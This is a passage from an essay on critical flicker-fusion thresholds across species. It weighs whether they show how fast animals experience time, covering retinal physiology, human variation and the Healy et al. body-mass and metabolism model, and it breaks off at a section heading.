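# Flicker-fusion thresholds across species as evidence about how fast time is experienced

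## The question and the terms it needs

A light that flickers fast enough looks steady, but the rate at which this happens differs between species. It is about 60 flashes a second for people, 15 for a leatherback turtle, and 146 for the pied flycatcher, a small songbird. If a lamp flashes 40 times a second, the person and the bird see a flicker and the turtle sees a steady glow. At 100 flashes a second, only the bird sees a flicker.

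The critical flicker-fusion frequency (CFF), or flicker threshold, is the frequency, in flashes per second (hertz, Hz), above which an animal sees a flickering light as steady. The threshold falls in dim light, so the figure researchers quote for a species is normally the highest found in any lighting. They measure it either by training animals to tell a flickering light from a steady one or by recording the retina's electrical response to the flashes.

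Some biologists, philosophers and animal-welfare researchers have taken these differences as evidence about how fast animals experience time. If the flycatcher separates more than twice as many flashes in a second as a person does, perhaps it also lives through more in that second, and perhaps a second of its pain then counts for more than a second of ours. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, a 2025 article, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen raises the possibility that people underestimate the lifetime welfare of whole classes of animals because they measure those lives in clock time. But "lives through more" can mean several things, and the strength of the argument depends on which is meant.

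### Resolution, duration and rate

Temporal resolution is how finely a sensory system separates events in time. Sight, hearing and touch each have a temporal resolution, but the flicker threshold measures only that of sight. Rethink Priorities is a research group that works on how to compare the welfare of different species. Its study *Does critical flicker-fusion frequency track the subjective experience of time?* likens temporal resolution to the refresh rate of a monitor. The higher the rate, the sooner new information comes in. The comparison is a good one, partly because you can infer rather little about a computer's speed from its monitor's refresh rate.

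The duration of an experience can mean three things. Clock time is what a physical clock travelling with the subject would show. Judged duration is how long a person believes or estimates that something lasted. Felt duration is how long the experience feels while she is having it. Mogensen separates judged from felt duration with a case in which someone is in pain for six minutes but believes before, during and forever afterwards that it lasted no more than five. Other things being equal, she is no better off for her mistake, because she still had six minutes of pain. So if the length of a pain matters by some measure other than the clock, that measure must depend on the experience itself, not on beliefs about its length.

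Some evidence suggests that judged and felt duration can diverge outside philosophers' examples too. In experiments by Sylvie Droit-Volet and colleagues, which Mogensen reviews, people said how fast time seemed to be passing and also estimated the length of tones or produced sounds to match them. The two kinds of answer were unrelated for tones of up to about half a minute, but a relationship appeared at longer durations. Reports of how time feels are also weak evidence. The psychologist John Wearden and colleagues argue that when people say time flew, they have often just looked at a clock, found it later than they thought, and inferred that time passed quickly, without any feeling of speed during the event. Almost all of the published psychology of time perception deals with judged duration, which is a problem for an argument that depends on felt duration.

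Rate of experience is how much felt time, or how many experienced moments, a mind has per second of clock time. People usually picture it as a film. Rethink Priorities describes a video that accompanied a 2016 study of bird vision by Boström and colleagues, in which two blowflies chase about at ordinary speed, "as seen by the human eye", and then at 40% of that speed, as seen by the flycatcher. The slowdown is almost exactly the ratio of the human threshold to the flycatcher's (60/146 = 0.41). Rethink Priorities takes the video to imply that the bird has a faster rate of experience than a person, and if so, the implied conversion from threshold to rate is one to one. But felt time and the number of moments can vary separately. A mind could have twice as many moments in a second, each of which felt half as long, and its total felt time would be the same.

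### Von Baer's short-lived people

The idea that animals live at different speeds is older than the data people now cite for it. *Time-plans of the organisms* (Magnus, 2011) traces it from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll back to an 1862 lecture by the embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer. Von Baer held that people can only measure nature against themselves, and that their unit of time is the time they need to become conscious of a sense impression. He put this at about a sixth of a second, or a tenth at the least, so a person had about six moments of life per second and never more than ten.

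Von Baer thought that other animals had different units of time from ours. A rabbit's pulse beats twice as fast as a person's, and an ox's nearly half as fast. He took it as certain that sensation and movement keep pace with the pulse, and concluded that rabbits experience considerably more than cattle do in the same time. He had not measured how fast either animal perceives.

Most of the lecture's force comes from a thought experiment in which von Baer shortened an eighty-year human life a thousandfold, to about 29 days, and sped up the pulse and senses by the same factor, so that the inner life lost nothing. Such a person could follow a bullet in flight. He would see the moon wax and wane once and suppose that it had gone for good, and he would know of snow only from his ancestors' records, which he might not believe. If life were shortened a thousandfold again, to some forty minutes, grass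 and flowers would seem as fixed as rocks, and a philosopher born at six on a summer evening would warn his grandchildren that the sun was sinking and the world would end in the cold. Someone a thousand times slower than we are would instead feel a year pass in eight and three-quarter hours, and would watch plants shoot up, fruit and wither. Von Baer was arguing that nature seems permanent because we measure it against our own short timescale, and he did not address how much the pain of rabbits counts.

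Uexküll (1864–1944) turned this into a programme of research on animals. He is best known for the idea of the Umwelt, the world as a given animal perceives it and acts in it. Von Uexkull (1934), in *A Stroll Through the Worlds Of Animals and Men*, asked readers to imagine a soap bubble around each creature in a meadow, filled with the perceptions it alone has. Each such world has its own time. Magnus explains that Uexküll built this time up from moments, the smallest units, within which an animal can notice no movement. The same span of clock time holds more moments for some species than for others. An animal with more of them feels the world go by more slowly than we do, and one with fewer, such as a snail, feels movements as faster. Uexküll used moments only for perception and measured action in other units, which depend on how quickly an animal's muscles contract.

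Unlike von Baer, Uexküll's circle ran experiments. M. Beniuc looked for the moment of the Siamese fighting fish, and Uexküll's colleague Gerhard Brecher measured the human moment for sight, hearing and touch, getting an eighteenth of a second each time. Because three such different organs gave the same value, Brecher reasoned that the moment was a property of the nervous system rather than of any one organ. His reasoning is a forerunner of the modern claim that a measurement made on one sense can reveal the speed of the whole brain. But his figure of eighteen moments a second disagrees with von Baer's six to ten, and with the sixty there would be if the flicker threshold counted moments. The count evidently depends a great deal on the task used to measure it.

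Researchers are still studying Uexküll's question. LSE's *New paper explores how animals experience time* (2026) presents an article by Ishan Singhal, Jonathan Birch and Anil Seth, who ask how an animal combines sensory inputs into one moment of experience, and how often it updates that moment. According to The Debrief's *Scientists Say 'Timescapes' Could Unlock the Mystery Behind Non-Human Perception of Time*, they object to using the flicker threshold as the sole measure because it captures the sensitivity of the retina and little of how experience is organised in time. They propose that researchers separately study how an animal pieces a moment together, revises it, attends to it, retains it after the stimulus has gone, and switches from one way of perceiving a thing to another.

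### When every pace is normal

If the flycatcher does have a faster rate of experience than a person, that would probably feel like nothing in particular to the flycatcher. A driver who says that a skid seemed to last five minutes is comparing it with how time usually passes for her. A hummingbird has no such contrast to make. Mogensen argues that to any mind perceiving the world in its usual way, time will seem to pass neither fast nor slowly, if its passage seems any way at all. The same would be true of a digital copy of a human brain running on very fast hardware, and of von Baer's 29-day man. His pulse, senses and thoughts have all sped up together, so a day, which corresponds to nearly three years of an ordinary human life, will seem to him to pass at an ordinary rate.

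The slow-motion film is misleading here because it shows what a person would see if she received the bird's finer samples at her own pace. The bird itself sees flies moving at their normal speed, not in slow motion.

So species cannot normally differ in whether time feels slow, and a claim that one species has more felt time than another must mean something else. Mogensen supplies a working definition. Time sometimes seems to pass unusually slowly or quickly for a single person, and presumably some psychological variable changes when it does. When Mogensen speaks of differences in how minds normally experience felt duration, he means only that the normal value of this variable differs between them.

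If time seems to drag for a person whenever some quantity *x* in her brain or mind doubles, and *x* in some animal is always double the human level, then by the definition the animal's normal felt duration differs from ours in the direction of slow time, although the animal never feels that time is dragging. The flicker threshold could be evidence of such a difference if it were a quantity like *x* or rose and fell with one. If a person's threshold stays the same while time seems to her to slow down, then the gap between 60 Hz and 146 Hz is not, on this definition, a gap in felt duration, and we would need some other link between the eye and experience. Experiments on people therefore have to come before comparisons between species.

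The definition leaves open whether an animal whose *x* is normally higher has more felt time. A person whose temperature rises by a few degrees feels feverish. A healthy songbird's temperature is above 40 °C, which would be a high fever in a person, yet nobody infers that songbirds feel feverish all their lives. To infer more felt time from a normally higher *x*, we likewise need a reason to think that the level of *x*, and not just a departure from the usual level, affects experience. Mogensen, who denies that felt duration matters for welfare in itself, also warns against assuming that there is only one such variable. Several different changes might each make time seem slow, and they might not matter equally, or at all, for how well an animal's life goes.

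### The inference in five links

The argument from flicker-fusion thresholds to welfare has several steps, and people who find it attractive do not always have the same steps in mind. The full argument is as follows.

1. **The flicker threshold measures visual temporal resolution.** An animal with a threshold of 146 Hz separates visual events more finely in time than an animal with a threshold of 60 Hz.

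2. **Visual temporal resolution reflects processing speed in the brain at large.** Where vision is fast, the other senses are fast too, and so are whatever thinking and deciding the animal does.

3. **Processing speed sets the rate of experience.** A brain that gets through more in a second of clock time gives the animal more felt time, or more experienced moments, in that second.

4. **More felt time means more welfare at stake per second.** This is a claim about valenced experiences, the ones that feel good or bad. If two animals have equally intense pains for equally long by the clock, the one with the faster rate of experience suffers more, and the same holds for pleasures. In its simplest form, where every step is strictly proportional, an hour of pain in a flycatcher would weigh as much as almost two and a half hours of equally intense pain in a person, and an hour in a leatherback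 as much as a quarter of an hour. Rethink Priorities accepts the general claim and warns against assuming the proportions.

5. **The same holds for artificial minds.** No eye comes into this link, which starts directly from processing speed. Electronic circuits can signal millions of times faster than neurons do, a comparison that Mogensen takes from the economist Robin Hanson, and so a digital emulation of a human brain might fit many lifetimes of experience into a few hours. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom include this speed among their reasons for thinking that digital minds could one day account for the vast majority of all welfare.

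## What a flicker threshold measures

When someone says that a lamp has stopped flickering, the flicker may have disappeared in the light-sensitive cells of her eye, in the rest of the retina or in her brain. Where it disappeared matters for the first two links of the argument. If the light-sensitive cells set the limit, the threshold mainly measures those cells, and we can't yet conclude anything about the speed of the brain.

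### From the lamp to the report

If the lamp flashes 60 times a second, the flashes come about 17 milliseconds apart. Photoreceptors, the light-sensitive cells of the retina, absorb some of the photons and respond with an electrical signal that lasts much longer than the flash. In a monkey's cones, the photoreceptors for daylight, the signal takes some 35 to 60 milliseconds to peak if the eye has adapted to the dark, and then it dies away. Two or three more flashes arrive before the peak. Their signals add to the first, which reduces the flicker to a small ripple on a steady response. In the review *Temporal vision*, Donner (2021) compares the response to a photon with a memory trace, to which the traces of later photons can add.

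A photoreceptor's integration time summarises how long its response to a flash lasts. It is the width of a rectangle with the same peak height and area as the curve of the response over time. A photoreceptor with a long integration time adds up more photons but blurs fast changes. The curve has nearly the same shape in all vertebrates, and even in flies, whose photoreceptors work by a different mechanism, but its timescale varies widely. A blowfly's photoreceptor peaks about 5 milliseconds after a flash in bright light at 34 °C, while a frog's rod (a photoreceptor for dim light) takes 3.6 seconds to peak at 11 °C.

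Faster flicker leaves a smaller ripple in a cell's response, but the ripple never disappears. Donner points out that a system without noise would have no flicker threshold, because it could detect any ripple, however small. Real cells are noisy, and above some frequency the noise hides the ripple even when the lamp goes completely dark between flashes. The threshold therefore depends on signal strength and noise as well as speed, so two eyes with equally fast photoreceptors could have different thresholds.

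The signal then passes through the retina to the ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve, and on to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station on the way to the visual cortex. It is unclear how much fast flicker is lost at this stage. The response estimated from people's sensitivity to flicker at the centre of their gaze peaks at about 125 milliseconds in the dark-adapted eye, less than half as fast as monkey cones. This suggests considerable extra blurring after the cones. But Donner also reports a more recent macaque experiment that found little loss of fast information between the cones and the geniculate, or between the cones and what the animal perceived. He cautiously concludes that human sensitivity to fast changes in brightness closely follows the output of the retina, whose speed is limited mostly by the cones.

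Older recordings pointed to the cortex instead. *Evaluating Letter Recognition, Flicker Fusion, and the Talbot-Plateau Law using Microsecond-Duration Flashes* describes how Walker and colleagues put needle electrodes into the visual pathway of macaques. The optic nerve and the geniculate followed individual flashes up to about 60 Hz, but the cortex never followed them above 34 Hz. Since Brecher had found that monkeys stop seeing flicker at about that frequency, Walker's group thought that fusion probably happens in the cortex. Pinneo and Heath, who recorded from two patients with electrodes implanted for treatment, argued that the firing of ganglion cells may determine fusion.

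In people, at least, some flicker reaches the brain without being seen. Herbst, Javadi and colleagues (2013) measured which flicker people could see as part of *How Long Depends on How Fast*, a study of how flicker affects the perceived duration of a light. Thirty people wore goggles that lit up their whole field of view, and on average they stopped seeing flicker at 49.4 Hz. The researchers also recorded the brain's electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) and looked for a rhythm at exactly the frequency of the lamp. This rhythm was present up to 87 Hz on average, and in six people it was still there at 165.7 Hz, the fastest flicker tested. A person's limit on one measure did not significantly predict their limit on the other.

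The EEG limits are rough. The lowest was 15.7 Hz, although every participant could see flicker at nearly twice that rate, so the recording must have missed responses in some people. But other experiments have also found brain responses to unseen flicker. Herrmann's EEG study of ten people, reviewed in *A deep learning based cognitive model*, found brain rhythms at the lamp's frequency up to 90 Hz, including when people were not conscious of any flicker. *Effect of change saliency and neural entrainment on flicker-induced time dilation* reports an EEG response at 55.5 Hz to flicker that was meant to be invisible.

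The brain can carry a rhythm that the person cannot see, probably in part because of how people detect flicker. Donner describes experiments in which researchers added random fluctuations to a flickering light, strong enough to swamp the eye's own noise. The retina blurs these fluctuations and the flicker alike, so the effect of its blurring largely cancels out, and the results show how the brain picks out the flicker. Sensitivity fell only gently as the frequency rose, as one would expect if people detect flicker from single cycles, with more chances per second at higher frequencies, rather than by adding successive cycles together. An EEG analysis does add cycles together, and Herbst and colleagues averaged five 30-second exposures for each frequency, so it can find a ripple far too weak to be seen in any one cycle.

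If you can see that a light is flickering at 45 Hz, at least one cycle has stood out from the noise. You need not have experienced 45 separate flashes each second, and the test does not measure whether you did, so the threshold does not necessarily count moments of experience.

Flicker also seems to have less effect when people can't see it. Alais, Locke and colleagues (2016), in *No attentional capture from invisible flicker*, showed a flickering cue at one of five places on a screen just before people searched those places for a target. People detected the flicker almost perfectly up to 48 Hz and were guessing from 60 Hz upwards. They found the target faster when the cue happened to appear in the same place, but only at frequencies they could see.

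### Light, rods and cones

For a given eye, the threshold rises with the brightness of the light. Over a wide range it follows the Ferry–Porter law:

threshold = *a* · log *L* + *b*

Here *L* is the luminance, the amount of light that each unit area of the lamp sends towards the eye, and the logarithm is to base 10. The slope *a* is how many hertz the threshold rises each time the light becomes ten times brighter. The constant *b* is the threshold when *L* equals 1, so its value depends on the unit of luminance.

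Donner fitted the law to human data for the centre of gaze and got *a* = 16.8 and *b* = 10.5, in the units of that dataset. At a light level of 100 units, the logarithm is 2 and the threshold is 16.8 × 2 + 10.5 = 44.1 Hz. At 1,000 units it is 60.9 Hz. Doubling the light adds about 5 Hz from any starting point on the line. The slope ranges from about 10 to 30 Hz per tenfold increase in light, depending on where the light falls on the retina. The law stops holding in very bright light, where cones slow down again and the thresholds of birds begin to fall.

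Flicker thresholds rise in brighter light partly because photoreceptors respond faster. In the centre of human vision, a tenfold increase in light shortens the integration time by a little over a quarter. Brighter light also delivers more photons, which give the eye more information about fast changes. In very dim light, photons arrive so sparsely that an eye with a short integration time might catch almost none in any one interval. A long integration time, like a long photographic exposure, makes faint things visible if they keep still but blurs or erases them if they move.

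Toads illustrate the trade-off. In experiments Donner describes, researchers warmed or cooled toads to speed up or slow down their rods, and had them hunt moving dummy worms in very dim light. Warm toads snapped more accurately than cool ones at the worms they detected, but they could not use the longer exposure that a slow worm offered.

Most vertebrates have two kinds of photoreceptor, rods, which are slow but sensitive enough for dim light, and cones, which are faster but need more light. *The Frequency-Response Electroretinogram Distinguishes Cone and Abnormal Rod Function in rd12 Mice* reports that mouse rods can follow flicker up to 19–23 Hz at most and mouse cones beyond 35 Hz. *Variations in photoreceptor throughput to mouse visual cortex* found that the visual cortex of mice also responds more to fast changes once the animal's vision passes from rods to cones. Later studies cited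 in *The Roles of Rods, Cones, and Melanopsin in Photoresponses* found that rods can follow 28 Hz or more, above the earlier classic figure of at most 15 Hz.

An animal therefore has at least two thresholds. Rethink Priorities cites thresholds of 18.4 Hz in dim light and 44.4 Hz in bright light for mice, and 25.6 Hz and 31 Hz for the bonnethead, a small shark. The bright-light figure for mice is uncertain. *The Mongolian gerbil as an advanced model to study cone system physiology* reports 30 Hz for mice, compared with 60 Hz for the gerbil, and in *Excitatory Amino Acid Transporter EAAT5 Improves Temporal Resolution in the Retina*, isolated mouse retinas had thresholds below 30 Hz at every light level tested.

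Healy, McNally and colleagues (2013) used each species' maximum threshold when they related thresholds to body size and metabolism in *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information*. This is a sensible choice, but the measured maximum can be too low if the lights tested weren't bright enough. *Physiological properties of the visual system in the Green Weaver ant* reports that the ant's threshold rose with light intensity, reaching 132 Hz at the brightest setting, so a brighter light might have produced a higher threshold.

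### Training the animal or recording from its eye

Chickens cannot say whether they see a light flicker, so researchers train them to show it by choosing between lights. In an experiment described by Rethink Priorities, Lisney and colleagues showed chickens a flickering window and a steady one, and gave them food for choosing correctly. They repeated the test at different light intensities and flicker frequencies until the birds could no longer tell the windows apart. The highest threshold was 87 Hz, with a spread of about 9 Hz either way.

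The alternative, a recording from the retina known as an electroretinogram (ERG), requires no training. Fischer, Scharff and Garm (2026) describe the procedure in detail in *Photoreceptor physiology of two species of crab spiders*. They sedated each spider with carbon dioxide, fixed it to a stand with dental wax, placed a glass electrode against one of its eight eyes, and put a reference needle in a leg. A light guide 50 micrometres across delivered light to that eye alone. The eye adapted to a steady light for five minutes, then received ten-second bursts of flicker at a series of frequencies, with 20 seconds of steady light between them. For each burst, they calculated how strongly the recording varied at the flicker frequency. They took the threshold to be the frequency at which this response fell to 5% of its maximum.

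The 5% is a convention, which Fischer and colleagues chose because an ERG does not reveal the internal noise of the photoreceptors. Other laboratories use other rules. In *Multiple rod layers increase the speed and sensitivity of vision*, a study of reef fishes, the researchers raised the frequency in steps of 5 Hz and judged by eye whether the retina still followed the flashes, but from 65 Hz upwards they compared signal and noise statistically. Differences of a few hertz between species measured in different laboratories may therefore mean nothing.

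A species can also have more than one threshold, as the spiders show. In *Xysticus cristatus*, which hunts by day, the large eyes at the sides of the front row had a threshold of about 25 Hz, and the small eyes between them had a threshold just above 10 Hz. If the flicker threshold measured how fast a spider experiences time, one spider would experience time at two rates at once.

The two methods often disagree, and the behavioural threshold is usually lower. This is expected if flicker can pass through the retina and be lost later in visual processing, as happens in people. The retina sets an upper limit, since an animal cannot respond to flicker that its eye does not pass on. But the animal may not perceive all flicker below that limit, and it may also fail the test for reasons unrelated to perception, such as losing interest in the food.

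The behavioural method is the better guide for an argument about experience. Jason Schukraft, who wrote the Rethink Priorities study, prefers it because it depends on what the animal perceives, though he adds that so many conditions affect the threshold that an ERG may come closer to the true maximum. I think his preference is right, but he overstates the case when he says that the method directly reveals a change in subjective experience. A chicken that picks the flickering window has shown that the flicker can guide its choices. Schukraft notes that visual information can direct attention without awareness, so the choice is good evidence of experience only if we already have reason to think the chicken makes it consciously.

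### How much the threshold varies within a species

A single subject's threshold varies with the level and colour of the light, the size of the flickering patch and its position on the retina. It also varies with the depth of the flicker and the brightness of the surroundings, according to *Neuropsychological and Neurophysiological Mechanisms behind Flickering Light Stimulus Processing*. Herbst and colleagues thought that their participants' thresholds were rather high because the light was strong and filled the whole field of view.

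Body temperature strongly affects flicker thresholds in animals that do not regulate it. Warming an amphibian's photoreceptors by 10 °C typically makes them two to three times as fast, and cooling a mammal's by the same amount slows them about fourfold. Mammals and birds keep their retinas warm with a heavy flow of blood, and swordfish heat theirs, but for most fish, reptiles and insects a threshold means little without the temperature at which it was measured. Donner complains that neither temperature nor light level is properly documented in much of the published data.

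Older people tend to have lower flicker-fusion thresholds than younger people, and one study of the common cuttlefish found thresholds of 42 Hz in juveniles and 24 Hz in adults. Exercise, fatigue, drugs and blood oxygen levels may all temporarily shift the human threshold.

Flicker thresholds differ widely even among healthy people of similar age tested under identical conditions. In *The speed of sight*, Haarlem, O'Connell and colleagues (2024) tested 88 people aged 18 to 35, who looked through blacked-out goggles at a small white LED in a box. Each person first turned a dial to speed up the flicker until it vanished, then slowed it from 65 Hz until the flicker appeared. Finally, they judged 50 lights as flickering or steady, presented in random order at ten frequencies close to their own limit. By this last and most reliable method, the average threshold was 49.6 Hz, with individuals ranging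 from 34 to 61 Hz. The researchers estimated that 95% of such people would fall within about 10.6 Hz of the average.

Forty-nine of the participants completed three sessions, at least a day apart. About 80% of the variance in the results came from differences between people and about 10% from differences between sessions, so the threshold is a fairly stable trait. It rose slightly from session to session, by about 0.4 Hz in men and 1.6 Hz in women, but only the women's change was statistically significant. Haarlem and colleagues made this comparison between the sexes only after seeing the data, and they want replications before anyone concludes that women's thresholds are less stable.

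According to the study, the spread among its participants is comparable to the differences between closely related species that live in different habitats or hunt different prey. This makes it harder to convert a threshold directly into a rate of experience. If the two were proportional, the person at 61 Hz would experience about 1.8 times as much per second as the person at 34 Hz. The study did not test for such a difference, and I know of no reason to think there is one. The proportional reading may still hold between species, since variation there could have different causes, but anyone who defends it has to explain why it fails, or seems to fail, between people.

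Individual variation also changes the comparison with the pied flycatcher. According to Donner, the 146 Hz threshold came from a single bird. Comparing it with the highest threshold in Herbst and colleagues' sample, 81.9 Hz, rather than the conventional 60 Hz, lowers the ratio from 2.4 to 1.8. Neither ratio is exact, because the lamps and procedures were different.

### Why the threshold is not a frame rate

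In a passage that Rethink Priorities quotes, the vision scientist Alex Holcombe (2009) argues that human vision is unlike a video camera because it has many temporal limits, set by its different mechanisms, while a camera has only one, set by its frame rate. Some of the limits in human vision are far finer than the flicker threshold, so a threshold of 60 Hz does not mean that the eye takes 60 pictures a second.

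The clearest demonstration comes from *Humans perceive flicker artifacts at 500 Hz* (Davis, Hsieh and Lee, 2015), in which ten people looked at light projected onto a wall and adjusted the background lighting until they could only just see flicker. When the whole patch alternated between bright and black, they stopped seeing flicker near 65 Hz, the textbook figure. The researchers then lit only the left half, then only the right, and kept alternating, which put a sharp edge down the middle of the patch. With this pattern, every viewer saw flicker above 200 Hz, the median viewer saw it to over 500 Hz, and several saw it at over 800 Hz.

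Davis and colleagues suspect that the cause is rapid eye movement. The viewers were free to look around, and people's eyes make small jumps without their noticing. According to Donner, even a very small jump can sweep an edge across one degree of the visual field in 10 milliseconds. At 500 Hz, one full cycle of the pattern takes 2 milliseconds, and in that time the edge moves a fifth of a degree, less than half the width of the full moon. Successive cycles therefore fall on different parts of the retina and leave a spatial pattern that even slow photoreceptors can register. Consistent with this, two viewers were less sensitive when the researchers blurred the edge by defocusing the projector. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody tracked the viewers' eyes and two of the ten subjects were also researchers on the study.

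*Anomalous contrast as an adaptive violation of the Talbot-Plateau law* (2026) reports that people saw flicker in outlined letters well above chance at frequencies approaching 250 Hz, although the same equipment had given a threshold just under 50 Hz for small solid squares. Above 90 Hz, a flickering light can leave a row of images during an eye movement, which *A Cerebral Basis for Visual Discomfort and Visual Stress* calls the phantom array. This effect lets people tell some flickering lights from steady ones at 1,000 to 2,000 Hz. In *Illusory motion and vection induced by a printed static image*, room lighting that flickered at up to 100 Hz strengthened the illusory motion people saw in a printed picture.

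Even without moving their eyes, people can tell which of two neighbouring lines in the centre of vision came first when they appear only about 3 milliseconds apart. A flicker threshold of 60 Hz corresponds to a cycle of 17 milliseconds, so a camera running at 60 frames a second would often catch both lines in one frame and lose their order.

Animals can react to light before their photoreceptors finish responding because the first connection after the rods passes on mainly the rising edge of the rods' signal, which varies much less than its long tail. The frog rod that takes 3.6 seconds to peak can still support reactions within a few hundred milliseconds if the light is strong enough. The brain can also make up for a slow eye by predicting movement. In the dimmest light of one experiment, toads would always have missed a worm if they had snapped at where their retinas located it at that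 moment. They often hit it, presumably because they extrapolated its path.

The flicker threshold measures one aspect of visual temporal resolution, the fastest change in brightness that an eye and brain can detect at one place. A species that ranks low on this measure may rank higher on perceiving the timing of events across space, or on reaction speed.

### The dim room

Schukraft argues that your flicker-fusion threshold at a given moment is not your rate of experience. If you watch a fly in a bright room and then dim the lights, your threshold drops and you can't follow the fly as well, but it does not seem to speed up. Schukraft thinks the best description is that the fly looks blurrier. He adds that even if it looks faster in some sense, the rest of your experience does not speed up, since the pitch of its buzzing stays the same.

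A mouse's threshold falls from 44.4 Hz in bright light to 18.4 Hz in dim light, a factor of 2.4. The flycatcher's threshold of 146 Hz is higher than the human threshold of 60 Hz by the same factor. If that difference meant that the bird had 2.4 times as much felt time as we do, we would need to explain why the mouse does not lose more than half its felt time when it moves into dim light.

Schukraft replies that only the maximum threshold could be evidence of how fast time is experienced. Your maximum does not fall when you enter a dim room, because it is defined as your threshold under the best conditions. He suggests that the neural mechanisms that govern felt time might limit the range of thresholds an individual can have, so that the top of the range is evidence about those mechanisms even though the current threshold is not.

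The reply is consistent, but it needs strong assumptions about the maximum. The dim room and the bright one differ in the amount of light and the photoreceptors in use, and Donner explains the top of the human range the same way, mainly by how cones and the retina work in good light. The maximum is evidence about felt time only if the pace of experience limits how fast those cells can run, or if evolution adjusted the two together. Schukraft considers both possibilities, and both require that animals with fast eyes generally have fast brains.

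## How thresholds differ between species, and how much size and metabolism explain

Von Baer supposed that small animals with fast pulses live through more in a second than large, slow ones. If he was right, and if an animal's maximum flicker threshold reflects the pace of its experience, thresholds should rise as bodies get smaller and metabolisms get faster. Biologists have looked for this pattern, mostly to learn which animals benefit from fast vision.

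### Thirty-four vertebrates

*Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information* was the first test across vertebrates in general. Healy and colleagues compared 34 species, from a rice fish weighing a fifth of a gram to a leatherback turtle weighing 354 kilograms. They expected large animals to have low thresholds because they turn slowly and gain little from seeing changes that end before they can respond. They expected animals with a high mass-specific metabolic rate (energy used at rest per gram of body) to have high thresholds because such animals are more manoeuvrable and their nerves can process information faster.

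Healy and colleagues took the thresholds from earlier publications, using retinal recordings for 24 species and behavioural tests for ten. They calculated metabolic rates from the oxygen that fasting animals used at rest. Because a cold-blooded animal's metabolic rate depends on its temperature, they converted the rates of fish, amphibians and reptiles to a common 25 °C. They describe no matching conversion for the thresholds, although these also depend on temperature. They also classed each species as foraging in bright or dim light. The dim-light group included nocturnal animals, fish from murky water, and the harp seal, which regularly hunts more than 200 metres down.

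They then ran a phylogenetic regression, which allows for related species resembling one another by descent. Its parameter λ measures how much of this resemblance remains after controlling for the other variables. At λ = 0, close relatives are no more alike than distant ones, and at λ = 1, they are as alike as they would be if thresholds had drifted at random along the evolutionary tree. The best estimate was 0, with an upper limit of 0.22, so the result is practically the same as that of an ordinary regression.

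Healy and colleagues compared models using every combination of body mass, metabolic rate, light level and measuring method, and chose the one that best balanced accuracy against the number of variables. That model used mass, metabolic rate and light level, and explained 79% of the variation in thresholds. The measuring method made a difference of only 0.5 Hz, give or take 5. The same variables were selected when they converted metabolic rates to 5 °C or 35 °C instead, and when they allowed for how reliably each study had found the true maximum. Adding brain mass, available for 28 species, did not change the effects of the other variables.

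### Working the model

The fitted model is:

threshold = 118.6 − 0.0002 × mass + 13.2 × log₁₀(metabolic rate) − 41.1 if the species lives in low light

Mass is in grams, metabolic rate in watts per gram, and the threshold in hertz. The paper's list of coefficients has a misprint in the mass term, but the caption to its graph has the correct value. Every metabolic rate in the dataset is far below 1 watt per gram, so its logarithm is negative and the metabolic term lowers the threshold, though by less at higher rates.

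Healy and colleagues used a mass of 67,100 grams and a metabolic rate of 0.00117 watts per gram for people. The mass term lowers the predicted threshold by 13.4 Hz and the metabolic term lowers it by 13.2 × 2.93 = 38.7 Hz, which leaves 66 Hz, compared with a measured 60 Hz. A starling weighs 75 grams, so the mass term barely changes its prediction. Its metabolic rate is 0.012 watts per gram, about ten times ours, so the metabolic term lowers the prediction by only 25.4 Hz. The predicted threshold is 93 Hz, compared with a measured 100 Hz.

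The table applies the formula to 15 of the 34 species. Metabolic rates are in thousandths of a watt per gram.

| Species | Body mass | Metabolic rate | Light | Measured threshold (Hz) | Formula (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leatherback turtle | 354 kg | 0.43 | bright | 15 | 3 |
| Loggerhead turtle | 135 kg | 0.08 | bright | 40 | 38 |
| Harp seal | 120 kg | 2.11 | dim | 33 | 18 |
| Lemon shark | 93 kg | 0.53 | dim | 37 | 16 |
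| Human | 67 kg | 1.17 | bright | 60 | 66 |
| Yellowfin tuna | 45 kg | 1.58 | bright | 80 | 73 |
| Dog | 14 kg | 1.83 | bright | 80 | 80 |
| Domestic cat | 3.1 kg | 3.94 | dim | 55 | 45 |
| Green iguana | 750 g | 0.29 | bright | 80 | 72 |
| Brown rat | 237 g | 6.79 | dim | 39 | 49 |
| Golden-mantled ground squirrel | 216 g | 3.35 | bright | 120 | 86 |
| American red squirrel | 215 g | 7.35 | bright | 60 | 90 |
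| Starling | 75 g | 12.0 | bright | 100 | 93 |
| European eel | 71 g | 0.13 | dim | 14 | 26 |
| Goldfish | 11 g | 0.13 | bright | 67 | 67 |

The formula's predictions are typically off by about 13 Hz. This slightly understates the error to expect for other species, because Healy and colleagues chose the coefficients to fit these same species.

Metabolism has a modest effect on flicker-fusion thresholds. A tenfold rise in metabolic rate adds 13 Hz, and the 150-fold range in the dataset, from the loggerhead turtle to the budgerigar, corresponds to 29 Hz. Living in dim light lowers the threshold by 41 Hz, and a species would need about 1,300 times the metabolic rate to offset that. The green iguana uses less than a twentieth of the energy per gram that a rat does, but it is active by day and its threshold is twice the rat's.

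Light is also the best single predictor. The average threshold in the published data is 75 Hz for the 19 bright-light species and 34 Hz for the 15 dim-light ones. This distinction alone accounts for about half of the variation among the 34 species, and adding body mass and metabolic rate raises this to 79%.

Body mass enters the formula in grams rather than as a logarithm, so its effect is tiny for small animals and huge for very large ones. It changes the prediction by less than 0.2 Hz for species under a kilogram, which make up 19 of the 34. For a four-tonne elephant, the formula predicts a threshold of about −720 Hz, so it doesn't work for animals much larger than those in the dataset.

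Only seven of the species weigh more than 15 kilograms: three sea turtles, the harp seal, the lemon shark, the yellowfin tuna and people. If you remove the mass term and leave the rest of the formula unchanged, the predictions for the turtles and people are 20 to 59 Hz too high, so the term helps there. But for the seal, the shark and the tuna, removing it brings the predictions closer to the measurements. The evidence for a direct effect of size therefore comes mainly from the sea turtles. Healy and colleagues also rated the methods behind all three turtle thresholds as suboptimal, so the true maximums may be higher, although allowing for such ratings did not change which variables mattered.

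Size may also affect thresholds indirectly, through metabolism. Metabolic rate per gram falls roughly with the fourth root of body mass, so an animal 10,000 times heavier than another would have about a tenth of the other's rate and, as a result, a threshold 13 Hz lower.

### Two squirrels

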